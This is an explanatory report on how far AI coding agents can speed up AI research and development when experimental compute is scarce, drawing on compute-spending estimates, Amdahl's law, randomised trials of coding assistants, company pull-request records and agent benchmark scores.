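# Can automated software engineering speed up AI development when compute for experiments is limited?

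## How AI systems are developed, and where coding comes in

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable, or cheaper to build and run. Much of that work is programming. Since 2025, the companies that train the most capable models, known as frontier laboratories, have given a growing share of it to coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic, one of these companies, that its AI systems wrote more than 80% of its approved code in May 2026. Automating code does not necessarily make AI itself improve faster, because research also needs people who can tell a promising idea from a poor one, and compute, the processing power of AI chips,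 to test ideas. New chips and data centres take years to build. How much faster can AI development go if code costs almost nothing to produce but compute for experiments stays scarce?

Suppose an engineer wants to test a new way of scoring a model's answers during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training reinforces the successful ones. A coding agent writes the changes in minutes, but the engineer then waits for colleagues to free enough chips, and the run itself takes days. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, states that the final reinforcement-learning runs for the larger reasoning model took about five days, including at least one day lost to instability. The team also had to run several experiments to find good settings. The whole process, from the start of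 training to the evaluation of that model, took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips.

### The steps of a research project

Before anyone writes code for such a test, someone has to decide to study scoring methods rather than new data or a different network design. Someone also has to design the comparison by choosing the models, their size and the result that would count as a success. Both steps call for research taste, the skill of choosing which questions, ideas and experiments are worth the work and the compute. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of frontier laboratory staff, officials and academics, assigns these tasks to research scientists, along with interpreting unexpected results and deciding which projects get chips. Research engineers write the code for the experiment, fix bugs, make programs run faster, assemble datasets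 and monitor runs for crashes. Many people do some of both jobs.

Writing code and data pipelines (the programs that collect, filter and deliver training data) is the most routine step, and Toner and colleagues see AI tools giving some of their greatest value in engineering. This step uses little compute beyond what the AI agents need. Running the experiment involves few decisions but a great many chip-hours. Interpreting the result again requires research taste, because a small gain may be noise, and a disappointing score may come from a bad idea or from a bug that didn't crash the code.

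If the result looks good, the team tries it again on a larger model, because small tests can mislead. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, discusses an example in a newsletter essay on software progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, matched the LSTM, an older network design, with about 6 times less compute in a small test and 26 times less when the training budget was thirty times larger. The last step is the final training run of the model that the company will release, which Chan and colleagues note can take three months or more.

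### How laboratories divide their compute

Laboratories use chips to train the models they release, to test ideas (experimental compute), and to run finished models for customers or for their own coding agents (inference compute). They rarely publish how much goes to each use. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 spending on R&D compute went to the final training runs of released models.

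The estimate starts from investor documents that journalists had seen. The documents date from September 2024, so they include projections for the last quarter of that year. They gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute in 2024 and $5 billion on R&D compute in all. Assuming three years makes little difference, raising the total to $6 billion and lowering the final runs' share to about 8%. The estimate of roughly $500 million for the final runs is less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI multiplied a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s by 90 to 165 days and by $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Even the high end of all three ranges gives about $1.2 billion for that model, a little under a quarter of the total.

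Besides experiments, the other 90% covers synthetic data (training material that models generate), basic research and any models that OpenAI trained and never released.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made the same estimate for two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. They compared a year of each company's spending with the cost of training the models it released over a year starting one quarter later. They estimated that cost from the number of operations in training, the likely efficiency of the chips and the rental price. For MiniMax, they estimated that final training runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending, but much of that share comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million.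 Without the Hailuo family, the share falls to about 12%, close to Z.ai's.

Two smaller developers have shared records of the chip-hours they used, so their compute use does not have to be inferred from accounts. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measures the compute used for Olmo 3. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the logs of 3,534 training runs for Moshi, a speech model that the laboratory Kyutai built in nine months.

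| Developer or model | R&D compute | Share in final training runs | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | Investor documents, estimated training costs |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | Stock-exchange filing, estimated training costs |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | Stock-exchange filing, estimated training costs |
| Olmo 3 | 8.3 million chip-hours | 17.8% | Measured chip-hours, without data generation |
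| Moshi | about 3 million chip-hours | under 4% | Run logs |

These sources agree fairly well, given how different they are. The development work on Olmo 3 (searches for good settings, data experiments, failed runs) would have kept that cluster of 1,024 chips busy for about nine months. Novel models also seem to need more experimentation. The final run took 15.5% of the compute for Moshi's fairly standard language-model component, while pre-training took only 3.9% for the unusual speech model built on top of it. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the new methods that frontier laboratories are looking for take the most compute to test.

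The company figures measure spending, not operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they account for a smaller share of operations than of spending. Morrison and colleagues wrongly draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact.

The OpenAI figures are also old. According to Epoch AI, the company has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, compared with less than $7 billion in the 2024 estimate, and coding agents now use some of that compute. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found no public data on what laboratories spend on inference for research. They quote OpenAI's statement of July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it doubled about every four weeks. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page lists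 a similar finding from October 2026, that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling every month. Neither figure shows how much of the research compute coding agents use. A 100-fold rise could take their share from 0.01% to 1%, which is negligible, or from 0.3% to 30%, in which case they would be using a large part of the compute that experiments also need.

### Code share, uplift and the pace of progress

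The share of code that AI writes is a weak measure of how much faster AI is advancing, although it is often used that way in public discussion. If engineers wrote as many lines as before and agents added four lines for each of theirs, AI's share would be 80%, whether or not the extra lines were useful.

Uplift is the factor by which AI tools increase a person's output, measured by either speed or value. An engineer who uses them to finish two days' work in one has a speed uplift of 2. Her value uplift is lower if the extra tasks she completes are less important ones that she used to skip.

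The progress multiplier is the factor by which AI tools speed up AI progress. A large uplift may not raise it much, since the tools may speed up the engineer without changing anything she depends on. Cunningham and colleagues account for this in their models, where improvements in algorithms come from total research effort, which combines human labour, the inference compute that runs AI workers, and experimental compute.

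Doubling the pace of AI progress is a reasonable yardstick for "meaningful" acceleration. Advances that would have taken two years would take one, which is enough to upset the plans of companies and regulators. This is still much slower than the "intelligence explosion" that Chan and colleagues discuss, in which years of advances fit into months or less. The pace could also double once and stay there, without leading to further acceleration.

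A claim that AI progress will double in speed has to specify which measure of progress it means. Researchers commonly use algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the training compute needed for a given capability falls. Suppose efficiency triples every year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues use in their calibration. At twice that pace, it would triple every six months, or rise ninefold in a year. But training compute also grows, by four to five times a year in the data they cite. If it keeps growing fourfold, the combined yearly gain would go from 12-fold to 36-fold, and overall progress would speed up by a factor of only about 1.44.

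An increase in the yearly efficiency gain from 3-fold to 9-fold would also be hard to see from outside. The newsletter essay from Epoch AI puts the gain at around 10-fold, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold, which includes both figures.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives a first answer to how far faster coding can speed up a whole project. Imagine a project that takes 100 days, 40 of them spent on coding. (The 40 is only for illustration; Toner and colleagues point out how little data exists on what AI researchers spend their time on.) Agents make the coding ten times faster, so it takes 4 days. The other 60 days stay as they were, the project takes 64 days, and it has gone 1.56 times faster. With instant coding it would take 60 days, a speed-up of 1.67. In general, if coding takes a fraction p of the time and becomes s times faster, then

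speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Instant coding would double the pace of development only if coding had taken at least half of the time. If coding became ten times faster instead, that share would have to be about 56%.

The formula assumes that each step starts after the previous one ends, but in real projects the steps overlap. An engineer often writes the next experiment while the last one is running. In that case, faster coding doesn't shorten the project, and 1.56 is too high. Overlap can also help, because a team with code ready for ten variants can run them at the same time if it has enough chips. If its chips are already in constant use, the additional experiments have to wait.

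How much faster coding can speed up AI development depends heavily on how large a useful test has to be. In the Moshi logs, runs that used less than one chip-day made up 42% of all runs and a negligible part of the compute. Kyutai could have run many times more of them with little extra compute. But 13% of the runs used 89% of the compute, and the team could not have run many times more of those, no matter how fast it coded.

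More engineering work can also help a laboratory get more out of the chips it already has. When the Olmo 3 team generated practice answers of very different lengths, a scheduling technique avoided an estimated 54% waste, according to Morrison and colleagues. Debugging and failed runs took almost 14% of the compute in the records that López-Rauhut and colleagues studied. Agents that prevented all of those failures and the need for debugging would have freed enough compute for about 16% more of the other work. This is an upper limit, since some runs failed because of poor design rather than bugs.

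Agents also change what people attempt. At the workshop described by Toner and colleagues, an employee of a frontier laboratory said he was using internal AI tools to produce around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, far more than he could have made himself. Amdahl's law does not account for such work, because it compares two ways of doing the same project. Participants also considered an "expanding pie", in which researchers who automate one activity keep finding that further progress needs something new that AI cannot yet supply. Coding's share of the work would then keep changing, so a speed-up calculated from last year's share of 40% could be badly wrong for this year's project.

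## Randomised trials of coding assistants

Applying Amdahl's law requires an estimate of how much faster people code with AI. Randomised trials can provide one because chance decides who may use AI, or on which tasks. With enough people or tasks, differences in skill and difficulty even out between the two groups, so researchers can attribute the remaining difference in speed to the tools. Comparing developers who use AI with those who don't gives a poor answer without randomisation, because keen users may have been faster to begin with or may work on newer projects. Comparing one developer's tasks with and without AI has a similar flaw if she chooses when to use it, since she will give the AI the tasks it handles well.

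Randomised trials work best for tasks that take hours, because a laboratory cannot repeat a project of several months dozens of times, with and without AI. Most trials also measure time or the number of finished tasks, not the value of the work. If staff with AI submitted more experiments to a shared cluster, colleagues without it would wait longer, and the gap between the two groups would exaggerate the laboratory's overall gain.

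None of the trials below included people who develop frontier models. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, examined such work in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). That assessment used company data rather than a trial, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

### Trials of early tools

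Sida Peng and colleagues (2023) asked developers to write a basic web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types, finished 55.8% faster, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026).

Zheyuan Cui and colleagues then ran field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with AI completed 26% more tasks on average, and the less experienced ones gained most. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), which summarises these experiments, reports little or no measurable gain for senior developers who knew their codebase. In another paper, Cui and colleagues estimated that weekly pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) rose by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. Elise Paradis and colleagues (2024) gave engineers at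 Google a set task, and those with AI finished it 21% faster.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, point out weaknesses in all three trials. Peng and Paradis used artificial tasks, and their participants were not working in code they knew well. Cui and colleagues studied real work but counted finished tasks, and a developer can finish more tasks by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

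The main limitation of these trials is the age of the tools. The Peng and Cui trials tested systems less capable than GPT-4, a model from 2023, and Google did not report which model its engineers used. Tools that suggest the next few lines of code mostly save typing and looking things up. The early results therefore give little idea of the effect of coding agents, which can take over the whole task.

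### METR's trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues at METR wanted to test stronger tools on real work. They recruited 16 experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects, where they had an average of five years' experience. The codebases were on average ten years old and had more than 1.1 million lines.

Each developer listed tasks they already needed to do, such as bug fixes and new features, and split the larger ones into pieces of two hours or less where possible. They also forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. METR decided at random whether to allow AI on each task only after these steps, so nobody could redefine a task to suit the tools. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's models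 Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long they had worked.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so the true slowdown may have been very small. Average times differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The 19% estimate corrects for that.

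In the 74 screen recordings that METR could analyse in detail, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information when they used AI. Instead they wrote prompts, waited for output and checked it. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's code took about 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw away all the changes and solved it by hand.

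Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five:

- The developers overestimated how useful AI was, and so may have used it where it didn't help.
- They knew their projects very well. The slowdown was larger on tasks of a kind they had done before.
- The codebases were large and complex, and the AI sometimes made unwanted changes in other parts of the code.
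- The AI's output was unreliable. Three-quarters of the developers read every line of it, and more than half said they often had to make major changes.
- The AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down, such as why an odd-looking line has to stay so that older software keeps working.

With only 16 developers, METR could not reliably separate these causes, and the authors warn against relying on any one of them.

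Unfamiliarity with Cursor seems unlikely to explain the slowdown in the trial, since developers who had used it before slowed down by a similar amount, and the others showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. It is harder to rule out that developers did more work on each task when they had AI, because they wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour they had forecast the task would take. If the extra lines were useful tests or features, developers may have been no less productive even though their tasks took longer. However, those who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks slowed down less than the others, whereas this explanation predicts that they would slow down more.

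The result applies to experts working in old code they know well. Becker and colleagues say the result is compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. AI laboratories probably have both kinds of work. The software that runs training on thousands of chips resembles the codebases in the trial, while a script for a single experiment is closer to a small new project.

### Felt speed and measured speed

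Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after finishing, they believed it had cut it by 20%. For a task that takes an hour without AI, they thought they had needed 48 minutes with it, but they had actually needed about 71. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with how long tasks took, at 0.59 without AI and 0.64 with it, but they were wrong about how AI would affect those times. Some said that working with AI took less effort, so they may have mistaken ease for speed. Davison asked Nate Rush, a co-author of the trial, about the gap for the IBM article *Does AI really make coding faster?*, and Rush replied that the trial did not fully explain it.

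The wider literature shows a similar pattern. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, found that studies of opinions and perceived effects were largely positive, while neutral and negative results were much more common where researchers used objective measures or statistical tests. The reviewers could not combine the results into one average effect because the studies used 187 different indicators of productivity and related outcomes, with a typical study using only five.

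This is a reason to be careful with laboratory staff's estimates of their own speed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. One can't use the error from the 2025 trial to correct such figures, because it came from 16 people using much older tools. Staff today could be overestimating by more, by less or not at all.

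### The follow-up and its missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as open-source developers were taking up coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* in February 2026, and warned that they were unreliable. Ten of the original developers came back and 47 new ones joined. The 57 developers supplied more than 800 tasks.

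| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| 10 returning, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| 47 new, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Negative numbers mean that tasks took less time. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 82 with it, the developer works 100/82, or about 1.22, times as fast. METR's wording, "a speedup of -18%", has confused some readers. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, calls the result for the returning developers "essentially unchanged", although it went from a slowdown to a speed-up. Others have overstated the result, and the blog post *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) objects to claims that METR had now shown an 18% productivity boost. Both new intervals include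 zero, so the trial would not have established a gain even without its other problems.

Taken at face value, a 1.22-times speedup in coding would save only about seven days in the earlier example of a 100-day project with 40 days of coding.

The new developers' estimated gain was smaller, which is a little surprising because METR had recruited them from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones, where the 2025 paper gave reasons to expect AI to help more. The difference could easily be chance, since the two intervals overlap almost entirely, or the new developers may have kept out of the trial more of the tasks where AI helps most.

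METR has good reason to suspect that many such tasks were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. One who did take part compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. The developers who expect the most from AI probably also benefit the most from it, so losing them lowers the measured average gain.

Among the developers who did join, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had held back tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without. For example, if a developer has one such task and nine ordinary ones that AI shortens from 2 hours to 1.8, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to about 18, a saving of 52%. If the developer holds back the 20-hour task, the trial measures a saving of 10%. METR argues that the bias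 is limited because only a minority of developers and tasks were missing, but as the example shows, a few missing tasks can account for most of the hours saved.

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had submitted if METR barred AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If developers dropped the longest of these tasks, work without AI would look faster than it really was, and the results would again understate AI's benefit.

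METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers who expected to lose a lot of time without AI had less reason to accept that loss. METR believes rising expectations of AI were the main cause of the missing developers and tasks, but the lower pay probably contributed.

Coding agents also made the timing less reliable. Developers often worked on another task while an agent ran. They could then record the whole wait or only the minutes they had spent on the first task, which can give very different results. Unlike the missing tasks, this problem could bias the estimate in either direction.

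On balance, METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on how much time AI saved these developers. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially. That seems right about the direction of the effect, but the trial gives almost no information about its size.

Some developers told METR that agents had shifted the tasks they attempted towards work that suits AI. That may not be the work that matters most, so the value gained could be less than even a lower bound on time saved suggests.

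### Newer designs

Saving time now can create work later if the code is hard to change. Borg (2025) tested whether AI-assisted code has this problem in an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. In the first phase, some participants added a feature to a web application, and the median time was 30.7% shorter for those who used AI. Borg treats that comparison as observational, because random assignment came only in the second phase. New participants then developed the resulting code further without AI. They took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the first developer had used AI. The experiment covered only one round of changes to a small piece of work, so it can't rule out problems that build up over years in a large codebase.

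PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrows expertise while boosting todays productivity* describes an Anthropic trial in which 52 software engineers had to learn a new Python library (a package of ready-made code). Those with AI finished only marginally faster. This is some evidence against the idea that AI gives large gains whenever code is unfamiliar, although people who are trying to learn may use it differently from people who just want the job done. The engineers with AI also scored 50% on a quiz about what they had just used, compared with 67% for the others. In AI research, a poor understanding of the code could make results harder to interpret.

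After its follow-up, METR considered paying more, running shorter and more intensive experiments, and giving every participant the same task. It also considered assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI. This would stop developers from holding back the tasks best suited to AI, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

METR has since tried another way to avoid the refusals, which is to give everyone AI and randomise only which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a trained model further training) run faster, using either Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast.

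The pilot is the closest of these trials to the work of an AI laboratory, and shortening a training script saves compute directly. But it covers a single task, and it compares one model with another, so it does not measure how much faster either is than working without AI. The eight hours also included only active human time, so a participant could save hours by letting agents run more tests while she waited. In a laboratory short of chips, those tests would take compute away from other experiments.

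## Code written and software released: records from firms

Randomised trials measure how long single tasks take and end long before anyone uses the code. Records from companies and open-source projects cover thousands of developers over months or years, so they can show whether more code leads to more finished software. But the developers chose when to start using AI, so researchers have to estimate what the same people would have produced without it.

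Many of these records count pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before someone merges them into a project's shared code. Developers can later revert, or undo, a change that causes trouble. A pull request can be anything from a spelling correction to a major new feature, so the count is only a rough measure of work done.

### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

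AI probably did not cause all of that increase. He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how it changed among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Pressure from management or a busy season affects both groups, so the comparison removes their effect. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Averaged over all the months after adoption, the gain was about 22%. Two stricter methods gave estimates of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Of the 113 supposed non-users in the comparison group, 36 had submitted pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written.

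The paper treats its estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because the company put no limit on AI spending, had many new codebases and pushed hard for adoption. Output rose by 44% in codebases created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% could be due to chance. The smaller rise in older codebases is consistent with the slowdown that METR measured among experts working in old code.

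The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. New features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance did. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. These figures don't measure the value of the additional code, and AI tools often write more lines than a person would for the same job.

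Reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from 19% to 84%. Pull requests that did get a careful human review took longer than before, so the company kept pace by letting more pull requests skip human review.

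The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and reverts did not become more common. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but more lenient review could also keep the merge rate high, and developers don't always revert code that is hard to maintain.

### From code to releases to users

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) examined what happened to the additional code after it was written. The study combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant site for hosting code, with Microsoft's records of who used its AI tools. It looked separately at autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises in real time, and agents that work alone and return a finished pull request.

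The study compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one who had not, using the non-adopter's records from exactly one year earlier. It used earlier records because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately. It also required both developers in a pair to have opened a pull request around the matched date, because people often pick up a new tool at the start of a busy period. The two groups followed similar trends in the eleven weeks before adoption. But anything else that changed between the two years could be mistaken for an effect of AI.

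As a check, Demirer and colleagues repeated the comparison for two products without AI. They found no lasting effect from a paid GitHub subscription, but developers who started using Docker, a tool for packaging software, made 23% more commits (saved sets of changes). Busy periods may therefore explain part of the gain from agents, but not most of it.

| Output, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
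|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,628% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +179% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +148% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +53% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated | +30% |

The often-quoted figures of 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases come from the last column. They are not quite comparable, because only the first includes autonomous agents. Without those agents, commits rose by about 145%, still almost five times the rise in releases. The sums also combine people who took up autocomplete in 2022 with people who took up agents in 2025, so no single group of developers increased its coding activity by 180%.

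The averages give a hobbyist the same weight as a full-time professional. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active, who probably resemble engineers at an AI laboratory more closely.

The figure for releases is the least certain in the table. It covers only the minority of developers who had released something shortly before adopting the tool. Those who adopted Claude Code released 29% more, while the estimated changes for Codex and GitHub's supervised agent were close to zero. Counting releases can also miss progress, because a project that publishes monthly makes twelve releases a year whether each contains five improvements or ten.

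App stores are another source of data on finished software. Apple's store added between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. The number of new releases rose less on Google's store and the store for Chrome browser extensions, and did not rise on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software. However, on the three stores with usage data, each month's new apps together attracted no more ratings or downloads in their first three months than those from earlier months had. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. These data leave out software that companies write for their own use, which is most of what an AI laboratory's engineers produce.

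### Speed and quality after adopting Cursor

University of Chicago economist Suproteem Sarkar studied what happened when the code editor Cursor made its agent the default. Schulz reports on Cursor's own website that companies merged 39% more pull requests after the change. That is close to the 1.46-fold gain at the company with the doubling target, but both figures measure only merged code. Sarkar also found that experienced developers were more likely to plan before asking for code, and that people who planned first accepted more of the agent's work, according to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* Part of the gain may therefore come from knowing what to ask for.

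*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared the speed and code quality of 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with those of 1,380 similar projects that did not. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30%, and a measure of how hard the code is to understand rose by about 42%. Both increases lasted, and in the paper's statistical model they were associated with slower work later.

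The gain may also have faded for less worrying reasons. The researchers dated adoption by a settings file that Cursor users add to a project, which shows that somebody tried the tool but not that anyone kept using it. Half of the projects had three contributors or fewer, and the agents were much weaker than today's. The gain grew over time at the company with the doubling target, where paid staff used newer models. Borg's experiment also found no penalty after one round of changes to AI-assisted code.

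### Why the gain shrinks

Review is the best-documented reason, since the company's records show the review queue growing. Testing and coordination probably also matter, although neither dataset measures them directly. If five engineers each finish a feature in a day instead of a week, someone still has to check that the features work together and decide whether to release all five.

When code takes less work to write, people also take on less valuable tasks. A developer might build a tool that saves her ten minutes a month, which she would never have done when it took a week. The growing number of apps without an audience fits that explanation, but another possibility is that users have no time to discover good new apps. Demirer and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

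They describe the loss between stages with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage grows by a factor of

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the previous stage's output, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily that output can replace human effort. When σ is below 1, the scarcer of the two limits the result. The values that best fit the autocomplete data are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ is −3. Tripling the amount of code then raises output at the next stage by 53%, and unlimited code raises it by only 59%. Lines of code pass through five such steps before release, so applying the formula five times gives a ceiling of about 9% more releases, however much code the tools write.

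Supervised agents have already exceeded that ceiling, with 20% more releases, probably because they also help with later steps, such as preparing pull requests, which people do unaided in the model. The model has two parameters fitted to five numbers, so the 9% is an illustration rather than a forecast. But it suggests that a laboratory would gain more from AI that reviews and tests code well than from AI that writes code even faster.

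### Gains that arrive late

A more optimistic reading is that organisations need time to adapt. At the company with the target, developers' output rose by only about 12% when they started using AI. In a less strict version of the analysis, it was 1.51 times the earlier level after three months and 1.99 times after nine. The researchers compare this with the computers that firms bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which benefited them only after they had reorganised their work. If the researchers are right, a study that ends after a few weeks will miss most of the benefit, and a year of app-store data may be too short.

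Better models could produce the same pattern without any reorganisation. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their gain dipped, then levelled off for several months, and rose sharply only after Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. This suggests that the rise came from the better model rather than from practice. At the company, use of AI grew as the models improved, so its records don't show which explanation is correct. Both explanations imply that measurements from 2025 are too low for late 2026.

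The company cleared its review backlog by letting software approve more of the work, but this may have made reviews less reliable. Nobody has measured how many serious mistakes the automated reviewers miss there, so it is unclear whether the change was an improvement.

### What carries over to AI research

We can infer little about AI research from weak demand for new apps, because an experiment doesn't need customers and is worth running if one researcher learns something from it. Laboratories can also skip review for scripts they will use only once, so their gains on such code may be larger than the company's.

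Review matters much more for code that controls a large training run, where a bug can waste days of chip time or produce a false result that misleads later work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines 2,135 public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no signs of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did. The gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. Human review therefore seems to have held up better in these public repositories than at the company, although their contributors may also have used AI less.

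Deciding which experiments get chips also remains a limit, since agents that prepare more variants leave researchers with more to choose from and interpret.

The agents' use of compute could also become a problem. At the company, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. A software company can pay that bill, but a laboratory short of chips may have to run fewer experiments. Most software developers can test a change with little compute, and even for them, most of the increase in code did not carry through to released software.

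## Tests of AI agents on machine-learning engineering

More code helps an AI laboratory only if it does something the laboratory needs, such as making a training program run faster. Researchers can test agents directly on this kind of work by giving them a working program, a goal that a computer can score and a budget of time or money. The goal might be to train a small model in less time without making it less accurate. The agent changes the code, runs it, checks the score and tries again until the budget runs out. Researchers then compare its result with what human experts achieve on the same task.

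RE-Bench, an early example that METR released in 2024, recorded how the scores of agents and human experts rose as they spent more time or money on the same AI R&D tasks. Agents did better on small budgets and people did better on large ones, and METR (2026) still considered this a good description of agents in July 2026. A likely reason is that an agent can try many standard changes while a person is still reading the code, but has fewer new ideas after that. RE-Bench's spending figures left out the compute for experiments, so they can't show whether agents or people made better use of scarce chips.

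### Scores beyond a week of human work

Anthropic gave its models a set of engineering tasks and published the scores in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. It expressed the thresholds in hours of expert work. The table combines the results in the card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, with the scores of two older models.

| Task | Human threshold | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
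|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel | 200× in 8 hours, 300× in 40 | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.3 in 40 hours | 5.7 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Speeding up training code | 4× in 4 to 8 hours | 17× | 34× | 52× |
| Training a four-legged robot (score) | 12 in 4 hours | 19 | 21 | 31 |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 90% in 40 hours | 69% | 66% | 77% |

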